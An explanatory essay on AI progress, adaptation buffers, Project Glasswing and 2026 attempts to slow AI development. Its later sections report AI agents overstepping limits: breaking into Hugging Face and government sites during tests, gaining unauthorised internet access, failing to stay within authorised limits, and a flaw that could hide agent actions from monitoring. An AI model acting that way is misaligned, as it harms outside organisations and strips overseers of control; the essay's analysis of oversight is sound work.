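METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, doubling about every five months. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The British government's AI Security Institute later estimated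 a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version, in which the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

METR is running out of tasks long enough to test new models. In May 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March had lowered some recent results by up to 20%. Even if the 16-hour figure were reliable, the model could not necessarily replace a worker for two days, because it would fail half the time and most jobs have vaguer instructions than tests do. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI could reliably complete coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

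Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's index has risen steadily while METR's horizons have multiplied, but the two may measure the same progress on different scales.

Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Use varies widely, from more than half the population in some countries to probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

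American companies have moved more slowly. In Census Bureau survey figures published in August 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using it in a little under five years. The survey is a poor measure of how much firms use AI, since a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised its whole business.

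Some young workers may already be feeling the effects of AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. This figure is relative, so if the peers' employment had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may also explain part of the gap. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers, but a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so young people could lose opportunities long before most firms reorganise their work.

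The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The law came into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Most rules for high-risk uses were due that month, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. New York was faster with its RAISE Act, a narrower law on the most advanced models. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and it takes effect 22 months later, in January 2027.

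### Which speeds can be compared

If time horizons doubled every four months, they would double almost 16 times between the proposal of the AI Act and the first possible fines. The number of doublings does not measure how outdated the law is, because some rules can remain sensible however much the technology improves, such as a hospital's duty to check a diagnostic tool. Other rules do age badly. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission's proposal, and legislators had to add rules for the models behind such products.

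Capability and adoption are also hard to compare. A time horizon has no upper limit, while the share of firms using AI cannot exceed 100%, so the time horizon will almost always seem to grow faster. Adoption figures also differ depending on whether they count people or firms, because a person can try a chatbot in a minute but a firm has to train staff and check its legal obligations.

A fair comparison covers one danger and measures, in months, both the time until it arrives and the time needed to prepare for it. For example, it could compare how long criminals will take to obtain a model that can break into hospital networks with how long hospitals will need to secure those networks. The answers may differ greatly between dangers, so a society could have plenty of time to deal with one and almost none to deal with another.

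### Where a society can intervene

Bernardi and colleagues describe five stages between a new AI capability and the damage it causes. The table applies their stages to an attack on a hospital.

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that is good at breaking into computers | The company trains the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals obtain the model or one like it | The company supplies it only to approved users |
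| Use | The criminals direct it at a hospital | Avoidance: countries cooperate to catch and prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | They lock the hospital's records | Defence: the hospital repairs its software and watches for intruders |
| Impact | Doctors cancel operations, and patients may die | Remedy: staff restore the records from backups and send urgent cases elsewhere |

Measures at the first two stages are steering, while avoidance, defence and remedy are adaptation.

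Modest measures at several stages can together have a large effect. Suppose criminals would attempt 100 attacks on hospitals a year, 20% would succeed, and each success would cost $10 million, for an expected damage of $200 million a year. If avoidance halved the attempts, defence halved the success rate and remedy halved the cost of each success, the expected damage would fall to $25 million. The gain might be smaller in practice, because attackers could switch to weaker hospitals, and a hospital that connected its backups to its main network could lose both at once.

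Bernardi and colleagues think a society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to do this. They warn that knowing about a danger may not be enough, since reducing smoking took decades after people widely understood its harm.

### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

The most advanced AI models cost more to train each year. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it becomes cheaper, because developers find more efficient methods and chips improve. By one estimate, the computing power to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

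A tenfold fall in two years means the price halves about every seven months. If a dangerous capability cost $100 million to develop and its price fell at the same rate, it would cost $1 million after four years. One company's claim is weak evidence for a general rate. The price can also fall much more suddenly, because once anyone publishes an open-weight model with the capability, other people can download it without paying for the training.

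In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that stopping the spread of AI capabilities indefinitely would take ever harsher enforcement. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would at first watch a few large plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

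She therefore wants governments to use the delay before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability or see it demonstrated, and ends when the capability is widely available. Defenders can use the time to train power company staff, build better security tools, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from an attack.

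Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their most capable models private for longer, and Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Better forecasting can also lengthen it by starting it earlier. For example, some companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. When OpenAI said that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

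Some people have told her that restricting access would be enough, because defenders could always use a newer model than attackers have. She accepts that this can help in some cases. But a hospital may still lack the money or staff to fix a weakness that a better model finds in its computers.

### The buffer against the time needed for repairs

Estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at about three months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months that December. These figures come from general tests, and an open model that matches a closed one on such tests may still be worse at difficult hacking.

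Anthropic made a more specific estimate for Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April 2026 as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That is about 8 to 14 months after the April announcement.

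Suppose someone finds a flaw in a power company's control software on the day the new capability appears. By convention, researchers give the software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. North American security rules require operators of important grid systems to check for new patches at least every 35 days, then give them another 35 days to install each patch or write a plan to reduce the risk. The process could take 160 days (90 + 35 + 35), or about 5.3 months.

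A hospital may have to replace a scanner that the manufacturer no longer supports. In the table, this is assumed to take two years, including the time to find the money.

| Estimated lag | Power company, 5.3 months | Hospital, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch: 3 months | Exposed for 2.3 months | Exposed for 21 months |
| AI Security Institute: 4 to 8 months | Between exposed for 1.3 months and finished 2.7 months early | Exposed for 16 to 20 months |
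| Anthropic: 8 to 14 months | Finished 2.7 to 8.7 months early | Exposed for 10 to 16 months |

Whether the power company is ready in time depends on which estimate is right, but the hospital is late under all of them. Extending the buffer by three months would therefore protect some organisations completely and others hardly at all. The hospital would do better to disconnect the scanner from the internet or keep backups than to wait for the replacement.

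Publishing a software patch makes organisations that have not yet installed it easier targets. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for an attack. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

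### Project Glasswing as a test

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations had access at first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries. It acknowledged that the first group had not properly represented power, water and healthcare. As a result, many of the organisations that take longest to make repairs started eight weeks late.

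Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the project's partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws they considered serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Businesses fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model that was already on sale. These organisations employed their own engineers and could change their code without asking anyone.

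Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and by 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

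Checking the reports then became an obstacle too. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). It began offering maintainers reports that no human had reviewed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of 97 such findings, all rated serious. Outside experts judged 85 fit to report, found that 11 were real but already known, and rejected one. The service is meant for teams that can already keep up with confirmed reports, so it does little for the most overworked teams.

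By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The company had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs in the previous eight weeks. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. That result looks much worse than the one for the 97 findings, but the two samples differ, and maintainers may disagree with a tester about whether odd behaviour is a security flaw.

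The figure of 217 probably understates how many flaws maintainers repaired. Anthropic updates its record infrequently, and VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it could attribute to the company. Maintainers also cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in how people see the project. Even on the most generous reading, finding flaws got much faster and repairs did not keep up.

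VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But defenders had access to the model before most attackers did, and there would also have been few attacks if this buffer had worked. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that outsiders cannot check the company's data. If he is right about the model, attackers may already have had similar tools, which would mean the buffer was shorter than it seemed. The AI Security Institute's tests are evidence against his view of the model, since Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

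The published counts track progress only until a maintainer fixes the code. Hospitals and power companies still have to install the new version, and the counts do not include those installations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the response to Mythos as preparation for the more capable models that will follow. If so, the main lesson from Glasswing is to pay for people who can check and repair software before the next such model is ready.

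### Defences that few people have tested

Bengio and colleagues divide resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps an organisation resist a cyberattack, isolating infected computers keeps the rest working, and offline backups help the organisation recover. There is little evidence of how well these familiar precautions would work against attackers who use AI.

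Screening DNA orders is one of the few defences that researchers have tried to defeat, and it proved much weaker in practice than it sounded. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known viruses and toxins. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had sent 38 companies disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and that 36 had shipped the fragments.

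AI can weaken screening further, but defenders can respond. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team told the software's makers before publishing, which gave them a small adaptation buffer. They used it to upgrade their programs, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team relied on computer predictions and did not produce the toxins, so nobody knows how dangerous the remaining 3% would be.

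Bengio and colleagues think societies spend too little on such work because its benefits are spread widely. A company that improves DNA screening pays the whole cost, while everyone is a little safer. The AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience to AI, which could narrow the gap if much of the money goes to resilience.

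Money for defence can also help attackers. A program that finds flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for a criminal. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### Measuring readiness

A government cannot easily tell whether it is using a buffer well without measuring its preparedness. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring three things for each danger. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make harm likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can do immediately after a shock, and adaptive capacity is what it is doing to reduce the risk in the longer term. For cyberattacks, they suggest counting security specialists and measuring how quickly organisations install security fixes.

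They tried the framework on Australia using public data and identified possible improvements in medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of dangerous materials, and government computer security. But they could not say whether Australia was ready, because nobody has defined how much preparation is enough. Also, many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank above its neighbours while all of them are badly prepared.

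High scores may not predict good results either. One source for the Australian trial was the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States and Britain the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had much higher death rates from COVID-19 than Australia or Japan. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws better than it measured whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. A similar score for AI would need testing against real incidents or realistic exercises.

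Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the framework to companies that supply AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They tried it on Microsoft's public documents, looking for features such as monitoring tools that would help customers notice and stop a failure. They warn that technology companies also use the word "resilience" when arguing against regulation, and that the term can shift responsibility onto the people who have to cope with the product.

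### Very fast progress and loss of control

Toner does not claim that adaptation buffers will be enough. If progress is very fast, several new dangers could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, and the same engineers and officials would have to deal with all of them. She writes of that scenario, "I don't particularly like our chances."

A buffer can also disappear without warning. Somebody might discover a technique that makes open-weight models that have already been released much better at hacking, and nobody could recall the copies. Forecasts based on the usual lag between closed and open-weight models would not predict this, because the models would already be on people's computers.

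Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience of criminals and armies acquiring better tools, but they have never faced machines that are more capable than people and act against human wishes. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines. The buffer would offer little help, because it is the time before a capability spreads from its developer to everyone else. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could do harm while only that company had it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

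Like Kulveit and colleagues, Bernardi and colleagues suggest adapting to a gradual loss of control by requiring human oversight of important decisions. They add that governments could remove AI systems that make bad decisions. These measures would have to be in place before institutions came to depend on the systems, however long the technology took to spread.

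## Who has tried to steer AI, and with what effect

Anthropic steered AI on a small scale when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. Since 2023, researchers, companies, employees and governments have made more ambitious attempts to change how fast AI develops or what companies may do with it. Determinists expect such attempts to fail because of rivalry.

### Promises made in advance

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before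 the letter appeared.

In 1974, biologists paused their own recombinant DNA experiments, but most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop training large models. Any company that ignored the letter would have gained from everyone else's restraint.

The companies wrote rules for themselves instead. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These policies contain if-then commitments, under which a company will add certain safeguards or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that such commitments were often vague and came with little justification. He defended adopting them early and improving them through use, as companies do with products, because research alone could take decades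 to produce mature methods. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company soon after publishing the paper.

A company can weaken its own rules as quickly as it can improve them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception applies when a promise to pause matters most, since a company far ahead of its rivals risks little by waiting.

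### The incidents of 2026 and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, though the Associated Press said only that the agents had probed the American sites.

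OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. The company released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers six days later. In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

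The September pause changed how OpenAI works. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of agents to try to escape from its systems, repaired the flaws they found and blocked internet access before resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

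In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November customers had a newer version, Astra 6.2, which the blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #196*. The decision kept one unreliable model off the market but delayed the product line by no more than about two months.

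### Employees

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was not binding, but people soon began using its phrase. By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had listed pacing alongside a White House plan to vet new models and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body to test them. Siegler thought the leading companies already seemed to have slowed down, like racing drivers behind a safety car, without any formal agreement to do so.

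In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with bringing such worries into the mainstream.

Employees can pressure a company in ways that outside signatories cannot, because skilled researchers are scarce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to show that they would fit in. A rival that believes them still has a reason to copy it.

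### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published an essay of that name on 12 September 2026. He cited the Hugging Face attack and argued that AI was advancing too fast, partly with the help of AI itself. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one that did not depend on anyone else.

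Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

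Most of these people had something to gain from the position they took. OpenAI and Anthropic led the field, and a general slowdown would have helped them stay ahead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics worried a slowdown would entrench the leading laboratories just as others were trying to catch up. Meta was one of the companies trying to catch up. Trump wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, while Beijing wanted to close the gap.

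In thezvi's judgement, the AI companies that promised to admit outside evaluators have let them in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Even limited access appears useful, since the review by METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the company then had to repair.

### Anthropic's delay

In Part 2 of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is one of the few costly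 acts of restraint that a company has undertaken on its own initiative.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead. OpenAI's 11 days would have used up about an eighth. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so it will recover some of the lost time.

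Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, is the most sceptical account. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for starting pretraining or will see when it actually starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its stock market prospectus of 26 October. It still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because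 a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Slowing down may also suit shareholders. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Only 27% of that, about $2.4 billion, went to paid use, and the rest went to training, research and free users. A company that trains less can therefore look more profitable for a while. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The saving lasts only if customers stay, and a company that slowed down alone could lose them to a better model. A leading company therefore gains most from a slowdown that applies to everyone.

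### A speed limit and a ceiling

In Part 2, Amodei also wants Congress to require risk assessments before a company trains a new leading model or uses it internally, outside tests, resident evaluators, and a waiting period before a much more capable model helps build its successor. He wants an agency to have the power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, but he does not quantify those abilities.

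The waiting period is his most original proposal. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The law would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days voluntarily. Safety work would be exempt. Suppose a company needs 120 days to produce each generation of models and cannot start the next until the wait is over. Without a wait, it would produce about three generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to 2.7, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between 2.0 and 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

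Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each threshold. The first test would be whether the company could still monitor what its models do. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the two as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

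OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures can hardly be compared between laboratories and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

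OpenAI cites its September pause as proof that laboratories need common standards. It argues that it lost ground by stopping, without knowing whether other laboratories were as careful. It may have lost ground, but it stopped because one of its models had got out, so the pause is weak evidence of what it would do without an incident.

Critics of both companies want stricter limits on AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he thinks companies can build them safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't be built safely. In thezvi's view, he never explains how the company would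 find that out.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act binds companies whether or not their rivals cooperate. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, order changes and take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and the agents of 2026 caused damage during tests and training.

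The duties that the EU postponed to 2027 and 2028 concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not the development of the most advanced models. The technical standards for those uses were late, and businesses had lobbied for more time. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. The amendment that postponed the duties also banned AI tools that make such images, from 2 December 2026. Legislators thus acted within a year on a visible harm while postponing rules meant to prevent expected ones.

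Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about half an hour of Anthropic's spending on computing in early 2026 (about $49 million a day). New York's RAISE Act is similar. These laws give the public information it would otherwise lack, but thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California and keeps another for its own use.

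In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, and the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also wants companies to stay liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that his proposals came just before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

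### The White House and Beijing

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Several of the companies already had such controls, so it is unclear what the accord has changed.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and a dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American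 leadership.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his version and the Chinese one, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither version includes a way to check compliance. Officials were still settling the details of the warning channel two months after the presidents had agreed on it.

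The United States and China competed throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records China's objections. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Neither side has to slow down to use a warning channel, so it could survive this rivalry even if a joint limit on development could not.

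### Late reactions or a change of course

The table records what prompted each attempt and what came of it by early December 2026.

| Attempt | Trigger | Before or after harm | Binding | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Release of GPT-4 | Before | No | No leading laboratory paused |
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | Expected dangers | Before | No, since companies can rewrite them | More testing, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
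| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Speed of development | Same month as the Hugging Face attack | No | Gave the campaign to slow down its name |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Agents reaching real systems | After | No | Weeks of delay and tighter security |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Its own safety standard, by its account | After its models' break-ins | No | Next model at least six weeks later |
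| EU AI Act | Expected risks, later also ChatGPT | Mostly before | Yes | Duties for developers, with other rules postponed |
| California and New York laws | Expected disasters | Before | Yes | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Followed the summer's incidents | After | No | Promises of audits |
| US and China channel, September 2026 | Fear of incidents and misunderstandings | After | Political agreement only | Details unsettled in November |

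Someone who thinks nobody steers AI can call most of this a series of late reactions that rivalry will undo. OpenAI slowed down when its agents got out, then resumed within weeks. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause when keeping the pledge might have meant losing the lead. Both companies went on releasing models, and the governments with the most power over the race refused to slow it. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI but was writing in his own name, expects much AI policy to emerge "amid this clamor" of one urgent problem after another. He gives the example of a wave of serious software flaws that AI systems had found that autumn.

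On this reading, Anthropic's delay is hard to explain. The company did not wait for its rivals, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, although Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models in July. He also says the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. The stock market listing is a possible motive for announcing a delay, but a weaker one for actually delaying, since the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce revenue and let competitors catch up.

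Those who think the course of AI can be changed have to explain why the changes were so small. The longest confirmed halt in training lasted weeks, and the companies that chose the dates also reported the costs. Barnett and colleagues consider the automation of work inevitable but accept that people can alter its timing, so a six-week delay does not contradict them. Their view would be weaker if a company kept to its safety standard after a rival had overtaken it, or if a law held every leading developer to the same standard.

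Anthropic's delay may soon provide a partial test of restraint. Amodei has said the company will extend it if security and alignment are not good enough by January. Starting on time would prove little, because the work might be finished. A longer delay while OpenAI released stronger models would be much better evidence, provided that independent evaluators inside the company could confirm it.
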